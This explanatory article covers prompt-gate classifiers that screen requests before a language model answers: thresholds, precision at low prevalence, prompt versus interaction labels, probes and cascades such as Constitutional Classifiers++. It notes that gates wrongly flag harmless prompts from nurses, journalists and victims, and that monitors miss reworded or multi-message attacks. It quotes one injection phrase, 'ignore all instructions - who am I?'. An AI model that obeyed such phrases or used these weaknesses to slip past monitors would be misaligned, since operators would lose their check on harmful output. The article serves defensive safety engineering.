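# High-recall prompt classifiers as gates before a language model answers

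## What is a prompt gate, and why is it set to catch nearly everything?

A prompt gate is a classifier that scores each prompt to determine whether it goes straight to a language model. Companies that run chat assistants use gates to keep requests for help with weapons, fraud or malware away from the model, or to send them somewhere safer. The score is usually between 0 and 1, and a higher score means the prompt is more likely harmful. The operator sets a threshold, and the gate flags every prompt that scores at or above it. Operators tend to set the threshold low when answering a single harmful prompt could do serious damage. The gate then misses very few harmful prompts but also flags a great many harmless ones.

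For early gates, developers reused tools built to moderate online comments, which did not distinguish a user asking for something from a model supplying it. In *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) treated classifying user requests and classifying model responses as separate tasks, and trained a language model from Meta to do both. The result was an early guard model, a language model trained or prompted to label text as safe or unsafe. The first version of Llama Guard is now of historical interest. *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, a comparison by Artificial Analysis in partnership with NVIDIA, covers guard models that developers can run in 2026, including Qwen3Guard, Llama Guard 3 and 4, IBM's Granite Guardian 4.1, NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety, Google's ShieldGemma and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard.

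### The path of one prompt

Suppose a user asks a chat assistant how to kill a mosquito. Before the assistant's model starts to answer, the system passes the question to the gate. The gate may also check text that the user never typed. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, the classifiers for Opus 5 run on every user request and also examine memory, files, web search results and content from connected services, any of which can trigger them.

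Say the gate gives the question a score of 0.12 and the threshold is 0.35. The question passes, the model answers, and the user notices at most a slight delay. If the word "kill" had pushed the score to 0.38, the gate would have flagged the question, and the next step would depend on the operator. Astroware AI's *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which describes an open guard model that classifies only prompts, lists the options as allowing, blocking, logging, routing and escalating.

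Anthropic chose rerouting for biology requests to its model Fable 5. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that when a classifier fires, the request goes to Opus 5, which is generally capable but has less biological knowledge that an attacker could use. If users turn off automatic switching, Anthropic notes, a blocked request pauses the conversation, and they can edit the message or manually send it to a less capable model.

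A gate can also have more than one threshold. *BanglaVeilGuard* (2026), a small classifier for prompts in Bangla, refuses a prompt when the probability that it is unsafe reaches 0.43. Below that, the classifier calculates its uncertainty, defined as one minus the probability of the likeliest class, and sends the prompt to review if this reaches 0.45. Everything else goes through. A second setting lowers the refusal threshold to 0.35 for deployments that need higher recall. A prompt with a probability of 0.38 for "unsafe" and 0.60 for its likeliest class would pass under the first setting and be refused under the second.

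A gate is easy to confuse with a check on the response, since either can leave the user without an answer. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) is a response check that reads the prompt together with the answer and estimates, at each word-piece (token) of the answer, the probability that the answer so far is unsafe. It doesn't score the prompt, but it needs the prompt as context because "Sure, here is the recipe" may be harmful or innocent depending on what the user asked to make. A response check can interrupt an answer halfway, and OpenAI describes stopping unsafe answers during generation as part of the safeguards for GPT-5.6. It can also catch a harmful answer to an innocent-looking request, which a gate may well let through. A gate saves compute when it blocks a prompt, because the main model never runs. Some systems use one classifier for both jobs. *PGuard* (2026), for example, has separate thresholds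 for the prompt and the response.

The other safeguard is the model's own refusal, which it learns in training. OpenAI trained GPT-5, for instance, with "safe-completions", which teaches the model to answer as helpfully as safety policy allows instead of sorting users' intentions into good and bad. A dual-use question might get a general answer with the dangerous detail left out. An operator can quickly change a gate's threshold without changing the model, but the model's own refusals have no separate score or threshold to adjust.

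### Where the score comes from

Small gates are often encoders. An encoder converts the whole prompt into a list of numbers. A classification head, typically a single layer of weights, then converts that list into one raw value, or logit, per class, and a softmax function turns the logits into positive numbers that sum to 1. Meta's *Prompt Guard 2* works this way, with two classes, benign and malicious, and its score is the probability of "malicious". It has versions with 86 million and 22 million parameters, both far smaller than the models it protects. It takes 512 tokens at a time, so a longer prompt must be split into segments.

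Guard models produce their scores less directly, because they are built to write text. Asked whether a prompt is safe, such a model assigns a logit to every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next one. To get a score, a developer looks up the logits of just two tokens, "unsafe" and "safe", and applies softmax to the pair:

$$\text{score} = \frac{e^{\ell_{\text{unsafe}}}}{e^{\ell_{\text{unsafe}}} + e^{\ell_{\text{safe}}}}$$

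This is the normalised probability of the "unsafe" token. It depends only on the difference between the two logits, so equal logits give 0.5 and a lead of 3 for "unsafe" gives about 0.95. *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification* (2026) uses this formula for models that judge images with text, after checking that each label is a single token in every model tested. If a label were split over several tokens, the first token's logit would not represent it properly. *ShieldGemma* applies the same calculation to "Yes" and "No" as answers to whether the prompt violates a written policy.

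*TWGuard* (Chu, Wang and Huang, 2026), which adapts a guard model to Taiwanese usage, skips the normalising and uses the probability of whichever label the model wrote, measured against the entire vocabulary. If the label is "unsafe", that probability is the score; if it is "safe", the score is one minus it. The two methods agree only when the two labels hold all the probability. If a model puts 0.60 on "safe", 0.30 on "unsafe" and 0.10 on irrelevant tokens, and writes "safe", the normalised score is 0.33 and the *TWGuard* score is 0.40. A threshold of 0.35 would then pass the prompt under the first method and flag it under the second. A threshold is therefore specific to the scoring method as well as to the model.

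Some guards compute a score without using a verdict token. The model in *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) estimates how probable the prompt's words are, first assuming the prompt is unsafe and then assuming it is safe. The score is the difference between the two log-probabilities, and it can be converted to the 0-to-1 scale. None of these calculations guarantees calibration, which would mean, for example, that 80% of prompts scored 0.8 are harmful. Calibration needs separate testing.

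Some services return only a label. Microsoft's Prompt Shields, for example, returns only true or false. An operator who finds that it misses too much has no threshold to lower, and cannot draw the curve behind measures such as AUPRC, which summarise performance over many thresholds. Open models can have the same limitation, depending on the software around them. Mozilla.ai publishes a library that provides a common interface to many guards, and its page for *gpt-oss-safeguard* leaves the score empty because the model reasons its way to a discrete verdict. The library's *Llama Guard* wrapper also gives no score, because it keeps only the generated text and discards the probability of the first token, which Inan and colleagues had pointed out can be used as a score.

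*Qwen3Guard* falls in between. It labels text safe, controversial or unsafe, and the Mozilla.ai wrapper converts these labels to scores of 0, 0.5 and 1. The labels alone allow only two useful settings, flagging "controversial" text along with "unsafe" text or letting it pass. When Chu and colleagues tried both on Taiwanese prompts, the stricter setting gave a better overall result but tripled the share of harmless prompts flagged, to 3.9%.

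### Recall, false positives and rare harm

A gate's recall is the share of harmful prompts that it flags, and its false-positive rate, or FPR, is the share of harmless prompts that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged prompts that are harmful. It looks similar to recall and FPR, but it is measured over the flagged prompts rather than over all harmful or all harmless ones. Prevalence is the share of all prompts that are harmful.

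For example, a gate with 98% recall and a 5% false positive rate might screen 100,000 prompts in a day, of which 500 (0.5%) are harmful.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged | 490 | 4,975 | 5,465 |
| Passed | 10 | 94,525 | 94,535 |
| Total | 500 | 99,500 | 100,000 |

The gate catches 490 of the 500 harmful prompts. It also flags 4,975 of the 99,500 harmless ones, so its precision is 490 / 5,465, or about 9%, and roughly ten of every eleven flags are false alarms. Precision is this low, even though 98% recall and a 5% false positive rate both look respectable, because harmless prompts far outnumber harmful ones.

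The general formula follows from the top row of the table, with each count written as a share of all traffic:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{prevalence} \times \text{recall}}{\text{prevalence} \times \text{recall} + (1 - \text{prevalence}) \times \text{FPR}}$$

At low prevalence, better recall barely improves precision. Perfect recall in the example would raise it only from 9.0% to 9.1%. Reducing false positives helps much more, but the FPR would have to fall from 5% to about 0.5% for half the flags to be correct. Accuracy is also a misleading measure, because the gate labels 95.0% of prompts correctly, while a gate that never flagged anything would label 99.5% correctly.

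Prevalence matters just as much. ToxicChat, a widely used test set of real user prompts, is about 7% toxic. At the same recall and FPR, precision would be 60% on ToxicChat and 95% on a test set split evenly between harmful and harmless prompts. A developer can therefore correctly report 95% precision from the balanced test while an operator sees 9% in service with the same gate.

Huang, Wan and Ou (2026), in *Prevalence Determines Precision*, measured an error of this kind outside AI safety, with a detector that looks for economic announcements in financial price data. In two pools of dates where real announcements were common, its precision averaged 95.5%. In a third pool, where they made up about a tenth of the candidates, precision was 18.3%, close to the 17.7% that the formula gives for that prevalence. Huang and colleagues conclude that recall and FPR carry over between pools and precision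 does not. This slightly overstates how stable recall is, since by their own counts it was 90% in one pool and around two-thirds in the other two. A change in prevalence alone doesn't affect recall or FPR, but real pools usually differ in other ways too.

### The case for high recall, and its price

At 9% precision, 91% of the prompts the gate flags are false alarms. Operators accept this mainly because false alarms and misses have different consequences. A more careful second check can clear a prompt that was flagged by mistake, but a missed prompt goes straight to the model, and a check that examines only flagged prompts can't catch it.

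The recall of the whole chain is the gate's recall multiplied by the second check's recall on the harmful prompts it receives. If the second check recognises 95% of the 490 harmful prompts in the example, the chain catches about 465 of the original 500. If the gate's recall had been 80%, even a flawless second check could have caught only 400. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes this arrangement for areas such as biology and self-harm, where small, fast classifiers with high recall select content for a slower reasoning model to review. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces this way of saving computation to object detection in 2001, when a fast first layer discarded most of the negatives so that heavier computation could be used on the uncertain cases. In the example, the second check reads 5,465 prompts instead of 100,000, and harmful prompts are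 about 18 times as common among them as in the full stream.

A response check that runs on all traffic can still catch some of the ten misses, so a prompt that gets past the gate does not always get an answer. The check helps less if the two classifiers fail on the same material, and their failures may not be independent.

The second argument for high recall is that some misses could cause severe harm, and it applies even without a second check. Anthropic accepted the trade-off in Fable 5's biology safeguards because misuse of the model in that field could be catastrophic. Artificial Analysis recommends favouring recall for clinical tools and child safety, but letting safe content through and tolerating a few misses for consumer chat and creative tools. The case for a very low threshold is therefore strong for a narrow set of severe harms, but weak for problems like mild rudeness in a chat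 app.

The example's 98% recall is also higher than current guards reach across benchmarks. The smaller version of *HaloGuard 1.0* misses an average of 9.5% of harmful prompts over seven benchmarks, which would be about 48 of the 500 in the example. Its false positive rate is 4.3%. Cutting the misses to 10 would take a better classifier or a lower threshold, and a lower threshold would flag more harmless prompts.

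Those harmless prompts come disproportionately from people whose legitimate questions share vocabulary with harmful ones, such as nurses, journalists, security staff and victims looking for help. The mosquito question is a real example. Lek and colleagues tested guards on harmless prompts of this kind, with alarming wording, and WildGuard, one of the strongest classifiers in their comparison, wrongly flagged 23% of them. Chu and colleagues found that 18 of the 21 harmless Taiwanese prompts that Qwen3Guard flagged under its strict setting concerned politics. With an average FPR of 5%, a few users can therefore get frequent false alarms while most get almost none.

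Low false-positive rates are also hard to verify. TWGuard's reported FPR of 0.2% would raise precision in the example to roughly 70%, but it comes from a test with only about 530 harmless prompts, one of which was wrongly flagged. Three more false alarms would have lowered precision to around 40%. With 99,500 harmless prompts a day, one error in that test corresponds to about 190 wrongly flagged prompts a day, and four errors to about 750. Whoever designs the next step decides whether the people who sent them get a refusal or wait an extra second.

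## Can harm be judged from the prompt alone?

The 490 catches and 10 misses in the worked example depend on an earlier decision about which 500 prompts count as harmful. A prompt label records whether the request is harmful. An interaction label records whether a particular model's response to it is harmful, so the same prompt can have different interaction labels with different models. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks how to get into a neighbour's Wi-Fi without the password. One model declines and discusses the user's own network instead, while another starts listing steps. The prompt is labelled harmful in both cases, but only the second interaction is harmful.

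Under the prompt label, a gate is correct to flag the Wi-Fi question whichever model it protects. Under the interaction label, the same flag is a false positive for the first model but correct for the second. A harmless prompt can also draw a harmful answer. A gate that lets such a prompt through is correct under the prompt label, but the interaction label counts it as a miss.

The choice of label can greatly change a gate's precision and recall. Suppose the model in the worked example would refuse 450 of the 500 harmful prompts, give harmful answers to the other 50, and answer every harmless prompt safely. At most 50 of the 5,465 flags then prevent a harmful answer, so precision under the interaction label is below 1% instead of 9%. Recall depends on how many of the gate's ten misses are among those 50 prompts. If the misses are spread evenly across the harmful prompts, the gate catches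 49 of the 50 and recall is still 98%. If all ten are among the 50, recall is 80%.

### One set of prompts, seven models

Mishra and colleagues measured how far the labels diverge by having seven open models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families each answer about 6,000 prompts from four public collections. Another language model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, judged whether each response complied with a malicious intent. Of the 41,944 prompt-response pairs with a clear verdict, 1,535 (3.66%) were harmful.

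Prompt labels and interaction labels agree on 50.46% of the pairs. Cohen's kappa is 0.06, where 0 means the labels agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 means they agree perfectly. The source collections label 53% of the prompts malicious, but only 509 prompts (8.5%) made any of the seven models respond harmfully.

Prompt labels are more useful than these figures suggest. The prompt label marks 53% of pairs as malicious and the response label marks 3.66% as harmful, so the two can agree on at most about 50.7% of pairs, even if every harmful response follows a malicious prompt. The observed agreement is very close to that ceiling. The published counts imply that a gate flagging exactly the prompts labelled malicious would catch about 97% of the harmful pairs, with a precision of about 7% and a false-positive rate of about 51%. Almost all of the disagreement therefore consists of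 false alarms.

It is less clear how much help users lose to those false alarms. Mishra and colleagues argue that users lose help they should have received, but the interaction label is "safe" for both refusals and useful answers. A user loses little when a gate blocks a prompt the model would have refused anyway. *WildGuard* (2024) labels refusal separately from prompt harm and response harm, and an operator would need that refusal label to estimate how much useful help a gate withholds.

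The models also failed on different prompts. Harmful responses ranged from 1.5% of answers for Qwen 2.5 14B to 6.2% for Gemma 3 27B. Of the 509 prompts that made at least one model fail, 159 made exactly one fail and only 18 made all seven fail. Another 43 made all three Gemma models fail and no others, probably because models in a family share training data and methods. If a gate ignored which model would answer and flagged exactly these 509 prompts for every model, only about 43% of the flagged prompt-model pairs would be harmful. An operator who runs a single model has an easier task because they can tune the gate to that model's failures.

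The gap is also partly due to where the prompts came from. In AdvBench, one of the four collections, "malicious" means a harmful instruction. In two others, from deepset and xTRam1, it means a prompt injection, which is text that tries to override a system's instructions. Injections make up about 84% of the malicious prompts. An injection can be as mild as "ignore all instructions - who am I?", and almost any answer to that is harmless. deepset also built some examples by joining an injection to a legitimate request, and a model can safely answer the legitimate part. The fourth collection, Chatbot Arena, supplied ordinary requests as benign prompts. The contrast between 53% and 8.5% is therefore a poor guide to how often models comply with seriously harmful requests.

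The judge seems less of a problem. Two people checked 1,050 pairs, and both agreed with the judge on 90% of them. Their labels matched the prompt labels only 57% and 61% of the time, so the gap does not come from the judge. But one person marked 161 responses harmful and the other marked 103, so the number of harmful pairs in the full corpus remains uncertain.

Hu, Wei and Atluri (2026) offer a cleaner comparison in *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk*. Annotators at Microsoft wrote 1,250 prompts covering sexual content, self-harm, hate and violence, and GPT-4 or GPT-5.1 answered each with content filtering off. People then rated the prompts and responses separately on the same four-level severity scale. In 61% of cases the response was less severe than the prompt. Checking every response to a prompt rated harmful would catch 109 of the 141 harmful responses, for a recall of 77.3% and a precision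 of 12.8%. The other 32 harmful responses followed prompts rated safe. Of these, 29 were at the lowest harmful level, three were at the middle one and none was at the highest.

Recall is probably lower here than the 97% in the larger corpus partly because the two groups define harm differently. Hu and colleagues counted harmful answers to innocent prompts, which the judge in the larger corpus would rarely count because it looked for compliance with a malicious intent. The 32 mild misses matter little for a gate against catastrophic misuse, but they matter more to an operator worried about hateful remarks in a chat app.

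### How much the prompt predicts

Mishra and colleagues next asked whether classifiers can learn to predict the interaction label. They fine-tuned five classifiers on prompts paired with full responses, then tested each with and without the response. The five included an injection detector built on the DeBERTa-v3 encoder, and LAYA, an encoder with a small decision head. The test set had 6,998 pairs, 3.56% of them harmful, so random scores would give an AUPRC of about 0.036.

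| Fine-tuned classifier | AUPRC, prompt alone | AUPRC, with response | Precision, prompt alone | Recall, prompt alone |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| DeBERTa-v3 detector | 0.444 | 0.683 | 0.465 | 0.610 |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.459 | 0.646 | 0.459 | 0.667 |
| WildGuard | 0.379 | 0.685 | 0.490 | 0.590 |
| LAYA | 0.510 | 0.706 | 0.478 | 0.614 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.052 | 0.885 | 0.071 | 0.851 |

For the first four, the prompt is quite informative. Their AUPRC without the response is 0.38 to 0.51, more than ten times the chance level, and adding the response raises it to between 0.65 and 0.71. But with the prompt alone, more than half of their flags are wrong, and they miss between 33% and 41% of the harmful pairs. Mishra and colleagues set the thresholds to maximise F1, which balances precision and recall, whereas a high-recall gate would use a lower threshold.

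Llama Guard 3 has the best AUPRC in the table when it is given the response and the worst when it is given only the prompt. At a threshold chosen for the prompt alone, its recall is 0.851, but it flags about 43% of all pairs to reach that, and its precision is 0.071. At the threshold chosen for full responses, it flags almost every pair when the response is missing.

These results don't show how well a classifier trained only on prompts could do, because all five classifiers learned from prompts with responses attached. A classifier trained this way may come to depend on the response and do worse without it, which Mishra and colleagues suggest is the likely reason for Llama Guard's collapse. A classifier trained only on prompts might do better, but it would still give a prompt the same score whether the model receiving it refuses or answers.

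A classifier may not need the whole response. With only the first 30%, the five classifiers reached roughly 85% to 95% of their full-response AUPRC, and Llama Guard's AUPRC had risen from 0.05 to about 0.78. Mishra and colleagues therefore favour starting the answer and stopping it if it turns harmful. They tested fixed portions of finished responses rather than a complete system of this kind, so it is unknown how many safe answers such a system would interrupt or how much harmful text it would release before stopping. They still suggest keeping prompt gates for the most severe categories.

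### Why a gate may still judge the request

An operator may want to forbid a request regardless of how the model would answer it. OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) describes monitoring for and blocking attempts to produce sexual content involving minors. Such an attempt would be unacceptable even if the model refused. OpenAI also tells users that rewording a request does not change whether it is allowed. *Policy Compliance of User Requests in Natural Language for AI Systems* (2026) turns this idea into a classification task that labels each request as compliant or as violating a particular policy, without considering any response.

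Requests can also be evidence about the people who send them. According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, the company classifies requests to GPT-5 by risk. An organisation that repeatedly sends high-risk requests gets an error and a warning email, and loses access if the requests continue, usually after seven days. A system that recorded only harmful responses would miss a user who made many harmful requests that the model refused.

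Gates are also more useful in front of some models than others. *ForeSight* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) put the same prompts to Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B and had three other models judge the answers. On CatQA, a set of 550 harmful questions, all three judged 256 of Llama's answers harmful, but only nine of Qwen's. A good gate would therefore prevent far more harm in front of Llama than in front of Qwen. An operator who replaces one model with the other can keep using the prompt labels but needs new interaction labels.

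However, a gate with high recall on prompt labels does not necessarily protect a compliant model equally well. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Karne (2026) argues that a miss matters only if the model would answer the request. Gemma 4 31B answered 60 of 647 harmful benchmark requests in their original wording, even with eight attempts at each. Karne then varied the wording and set seven monitors to a 1% false-positive rate. Every monitor caught a larger share of the requests the model refused than of those it answered, by a factor of 1.1 to 6.4. Misses therefore tend to fall on the requests where they do the most damage, as in the version of the worked example where recall drops to 80%. Karne recommends reporting recall on the requests a model would answer alongside the usual figure, which keeps the prompt label but shows what the gate adds to the model's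 own refusals. The argument applies less to uses such as spotting repeat offenders, where catching an attempt is valuable even if the model would have refused.

Another reason to judge the prompt is that a gate can block it before the model writes anything. With a response check, the user may read a harmful opening before the check stops the answer. Operators can get part of this benefit by holding the text back. For some users who may be violating its policies, OpenAI delays the start of a streamed response until additional checks pass, and shows nothing if they fail. The user waits longer, and the operator may still pay for an answer that nobody sees.

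### Predicting harm at the first token

A compromise between reading the prompt and reading the response is to examine the model's internal state as it begins to answer. *ForeSight* aims to predict the interaction label from the model's hidden states (the lists of numbers computed at each layer) immediately after the first token of the response, without waiting for more text.

Wang and colleagues let each model finish its responses and kept those on which the three judges agreed. They then trained a simple classifier for every layer, with a penalty that pushes most of its weights towards zero, and kept the numbers with large weights. They grouped numbers that rose and fell together across prompts, averaged each group, and passed the averages to a small neural network. For Llama 3.1 8B on HarmEval, one of five test sets, this cut 92,160 numbers to 648 and raised F1 from about 74 to about 79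 on a scale of 100.

Across the five test sets, the detector's F1 was 64 to 79 for Llama and 72 to 83 for Qwen, the highest of the compared methods in nine of ten cases. Qwen's F1 of 83 on HarmEval is fragile because only nine of its answers to those prompts were unanimously judged harmful, leaving one or two in the test split. The F1 values also appear to be averages over the harmful and safe classes. If so, a detector that never flags anything would score nearly 50 when harm is rare. When Wang and colleagues trained the detector on one set and tested it on the other four, average F1 fell to between 42 and 59 for Llama and between 59 and 72 for Qwen.

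The detector did worse on the hidden state just before the first token, which suggests that beginning the answer adds information. But Wang and colleagues did not retrain the first-token detector for that earlier state, and a retrained one might do better. Some false alarms came from sensitive prompts that received safe answers, which means the detector's output still depended partly on the request. The detector also needs access to hidden states, so operators who can reach the model only through a company's interface cannot use it.

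*Prefix Probing* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) takes its measurement at a similar moment, but uses it to predict whether the prompt is labelled harmful. Its score is the average log-probability a model assigns to refusing openings, such as "Sorry, I cannot", minus the average for agreeing ones, and a high score marks the prompt as harmful. Average F1 over five test sets was between 79 and 86 for the eight models tested. A strong tendency to refuse raises this score but makes a harmful response less likely, so *Prefix Probing* should flag a harmful request that the model is about to refuse, while *ForeSight* should not.

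*Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, by a separate team (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, 2026), examined which of these signals internal monitors pick up. The team tested 15 models on prompts reworded so that harmful requests looked harmless and harmless ones looked harmful. Readings at the end of the request depended little on whether that particular model would refuse, while readings just before the reply tracked whether it would. The team then set each monitor to flag as many harmless prompts as the model itself refused, typically 4.5%. The models' refusals caught 32% of the harmful prompts. Latent Guard, an existing monitor, caught 44% when it read the model's state just before the reply and 23% when it read the state at the end of the request.

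Much of the gain from 32% to 44% comes from how the team counted refusals, by searching replies for stock phrases. Of 135 replies to harmful prompts that this method counted as answers, only 13 gave harmful help. Most of the others were partial, sanitised or refusals in different words. The better-performing reading therefore largely repeats the model's own decision, which is a weakness in a gate meant to protect a model that complies. Readings from the end of the request are more independent of that decision, but they contained little information that the text did not. A simple classifier trained on them caught 31.5% of the harmful prompts, against 32.7% for one trained on only the text of the same examples, although the internal readings did better on harmful requests framed persuasively.

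## What happens to the prompts a gate flags?

The gate in the worked example flags 5,465 prompts a day, and only 490 of them are harmful. The operator can block all the flagged prompts, send them to a weaker model, have people read them, or pass them to a second classifier. Many systems combine these options. The choice determines how false alarms affect the people who sent the 4,975 harmless prompts, and how many of the 490 harmful ones still lead to a dangerous answer.

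### Blocking, rerouting and human review

Blocking every flagged prompt keeps the gate's full 98% recall and needs no further computation, but it refuses about one prompt in 18, which is far too many for a general assistant. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that an earlier Anthropic system refused 0.38% of production traffic, and they say that this rate and the computation the system required limited its use. The example gate's refusal rate is 14 times as high. Blocking therefore suits gates with a very low false-positive rate, or narrow services whose users rarely come near the forbidden topic.

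Rerouting gives the user an answer, but from a weaker model. Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026 with safeguards of this kind, and flagged biology requests now go to Opus 5. A student whose harmless question triggers the classifier gets a somewhat less expert reply instead of a refusal. Rerouting protects only because the second model is less capable, so it makes sense when the harm depends on knowledge the weaker model lacks. It would do little against hateful messages, which a weak model can write just as well. Operators who reroute also need interaction labels for the weaker model, because that model now answers the riskiest prompts.

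OpenAI tried a coarser form of rerouting for cybersecurity but has since dropped it. With GPT-5.3 Codex, a coding model, the company moved users whose activity showed suspicious patterns to a model with weaker hacking skills. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), it now blocks individual messages when classifiers indicate a high risk of harmful intent, and combines this with measures against whole accounts. Mistakenly blocking one message does less damage than mistakenly downgrading everything a person asks. The new blocks are asynchronous, meaning the check runs alongside the model instead of holding the prompt back, so they are not strictly gates.

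Human review is too slow and expensive for most flagged prompts. If each took two minutes to review, the example's flags would require 182 hours of reading a day, and few users would wait for the result. Companies therefore tend to use people to judge accounts afterwards. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes using automated checks and biological-threat experts to find and ban users who are trying to create a biological threat. Before launch, OpenAI tested this process on two days of traffic from its red teamers, the people it had recruited to probe the safeguards. Every active red teamer ended up in the high-risk queue, and staff banned their accounts. This result is encouraging for recall, but red teamers are the easiest users to catch because they send harmful requests all day. The test also doesn't show how many innocent users would end up in the same queue.

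Manual review also requires stored text, and some business customers have agreements under which OpenAI keeps none of their data. For GPT-5.4, OpenAI uses manual review only on services without such agreements. For customers with them, it relies on automatic blocks, except where the user has joined a vetted-access programme for security work. That programme partly remedies false alarms, since OpenAI expects its monitors to flag some important and legitimate uses.

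### Adding a second classifier

Suppose the operator sends the flagged prompts to a slower, more careful classifier, which flags 95% of the harmful prompts it receives and 2% of the harmless ones. The system blocks only the prompts that both classifiers flag.

| | Gate blocks outright | Second classifier decides |
|---|---:|---:|
| Harmful prompts blocked | 490 | about 465 |
| Harmless prompts blocked | 4,975 | about 100 |
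| Recall | 98% | 93.1% |
| Precision | 9% | 82% |
| Share of all traffic blocked | 5.5% | 0.6% |

The second classifier removes almost all of the false alarms but lets through about 25 harmful prompts a day that the gate had flagged. It also makes human review of the remaining blocks realistic, at about 19 hours a day instead of 182. The gate accounts for only 10 of the 35 or so harmful prompts that now get through each day, so improving it would help less than improving the second classifier. The system's recall would rise to 95% with a perfect gate and to 98% with a perfect second classifier.

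The chain's false-positive rate follows the same product rule as its recall:

$$\text{system recall} = \text{recall}_1 \times \text{recall}_{2 \mid \text{flagged}}$$

$$\text{system FPR} = \text{FPR}_1 \times \text{FPR}_{2 \mid \text{flagged}}$$

In the example, these give 0.98 × 0.95 = 93.1% and 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.1%. The second classifier's rates must be measured on prompts that the gate has flagged, because those prompts are not typical. The harmless ones are disproportionately questions with alarming wording, and whatever caused the gate to flag them may cause the second classifier to flag them too.

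Ignoring this can cause a large error. Suppose the 95% and 2% came from a test on ordinary traffic. The second classifier would wrongly flag 1,990 of the day's 99,500 harmless prompts. In the worst case, the gate also flags all 1,990. The second classifier then wrongly blocks 40% of the 4,975 harmless prompts it receives, and the system's precision is about 19% instead of 82%.

Correlated errors have the opposite effect on recall. A second-stage classifier with 95% recall on all traffic would miss 25 of the 500 harmful prompts. If those 25 include the ten that the gate misses, the system misses 25 in total, for a recall of 95%. If there is no overlap, it misses 35, for a recall of 93%. Shared misses therefore do little harm in a chain that blocks only what both stages flag. They matter much more when either check can block on its own, as with a response check that runs on all traffic.

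### Two thresholds instead of one

In the chain above, the second classifier examines every flagged prompt, including those that the gate scored close to 1. Google DeepMind's design in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* avoids this with two thresholds. If the first classifier gives a score *s*, the system does one of three things:

$$\text{action} = \begin{cases} \text{pass} & \text{if } s \le \tau_1 \\ \text{ask a language model} & \text{if } \tau_1 < s < \tau_2 \\ \text{flag} & \text{if } s \ge \tau_2 \end{cases}$$

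The lower threshold works like the gate's usual threshold. If a prompt scores above the upper threshold, the first classifier flags it by itself. System recall is the share of harmful prompts above the upper threshold, plus the share between the thresholds multiplied by the language model's recall on those prompts.

Suppose 300 of the 490 harmful prompts and 50 of the 4,975 harmless ones score above an upper threshold. The other 5,115 go to the second classifier. If it still has 95% recall and a 2% false-positive rate, the system flags about 480 harmful and 150 harmless prompts. Recall rises from 93.1% to 96.1%, and precision falls from 82% to 76%. In practice, the second classifier would probably do worse than before, because the easy harmful prompts no longer reach it.

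Google DeepMind's first classifier is a probe, a small classifier that uses the numbers a language model computes internally as it processes text. Gemini computes these numbers anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. But Gemini has to process the prompt before the probe can score it, so a block saves only the computation needed to write an answer. The probe screens for requests to help with cyberattacks, and it is a prompt gate because it scores only the prompt.

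The researchers compared the probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general language model they instructed to classify the same prompts. The probe's weighted error was 2.64% and Flash's was 2.04%, but Flash cost more than 10,000 times as much to run. A cascade that sent about 8% of prompts to Flash had a lower error than either alone. The researchers also report that a cascade can beat Flash at roughly a fiftieth of its cost. That figure may describe a different setting, since sending 8% of prompts to Flash would cost about a twelfth as much as sending them all if prompts were equally long.

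Sending more prompts to Flash eventually made the results worse. When the probe's score is extreme, it seems to be more reliable than Flash's classification, so a more expensive classifier should not automatically override the probe. However, the error bars of most settings overlap, so the evidence for their exact ranking is weak.

The error is also low because the researchers' measure weights false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as misses. At the threshold they chose, the probe flagged only 0.7% of ordinary short prompts, but it missed 8.6% of short attack prompts and 26% of attacks spread over several messages. An operator who wanted to miss very few attacks would have to lower the bottom threshold and send more than 8% of prompts to the language model. Some attacks would still get through, because Flash itself missed 8.6% of the short attacks and 13.5% of those spread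 over several messages.

### A probe followed by a classifier

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers++ also starts with a probe, but after assessing the prompt it keeps scoring the exchange while Claude writes its answer. The system protects Claude Sonnet 4.5 against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

At every token, the probe computes a weighted sum of Claude's internal numbers from all layers. A running average smooths the results, so that one odd token can't trigger an alarm. When the average passes a threshold, the exchange goes to a separate classifier that Anthropic trained from Claude Haiku 4.5. The system then combines the two raw scores (logits):

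$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\, z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\, z_{\text{classifier}}$$

Each training label covers a whole exchange, but a harmful exchange can begin harmlessly. Training the probe to classify every token of such an exchange as harmful would teach it to flag harmless openings. Cunningham and colleagues therefore gave the most weight in training to the tokens where the probe's harm scores are highest, so the probe isn't penalized for classifying the opening as harmless.

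The probe replaced the first stage of an earlier cascade, which used most of the compute. That first stage was a language model about a third the size of the second, and it examined every exchange, passing only about 10% of traffic to the second stage. If examining one exchange takes 1 unit of compute at the second stage and a third of a unit at the first, the average is 0.33 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43 units, and the first stage accounts for 77% of it. Making the second stage more efficient or using it less would have saved little, while switching the first stage to a probe, which needs almost no compute, removed most of the total.

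| Anthropic system | Relative computing cost | Production traffic refused | Serious vulnerabilities found by testers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Separate prompt and response classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
| Small model, then larger classifier | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

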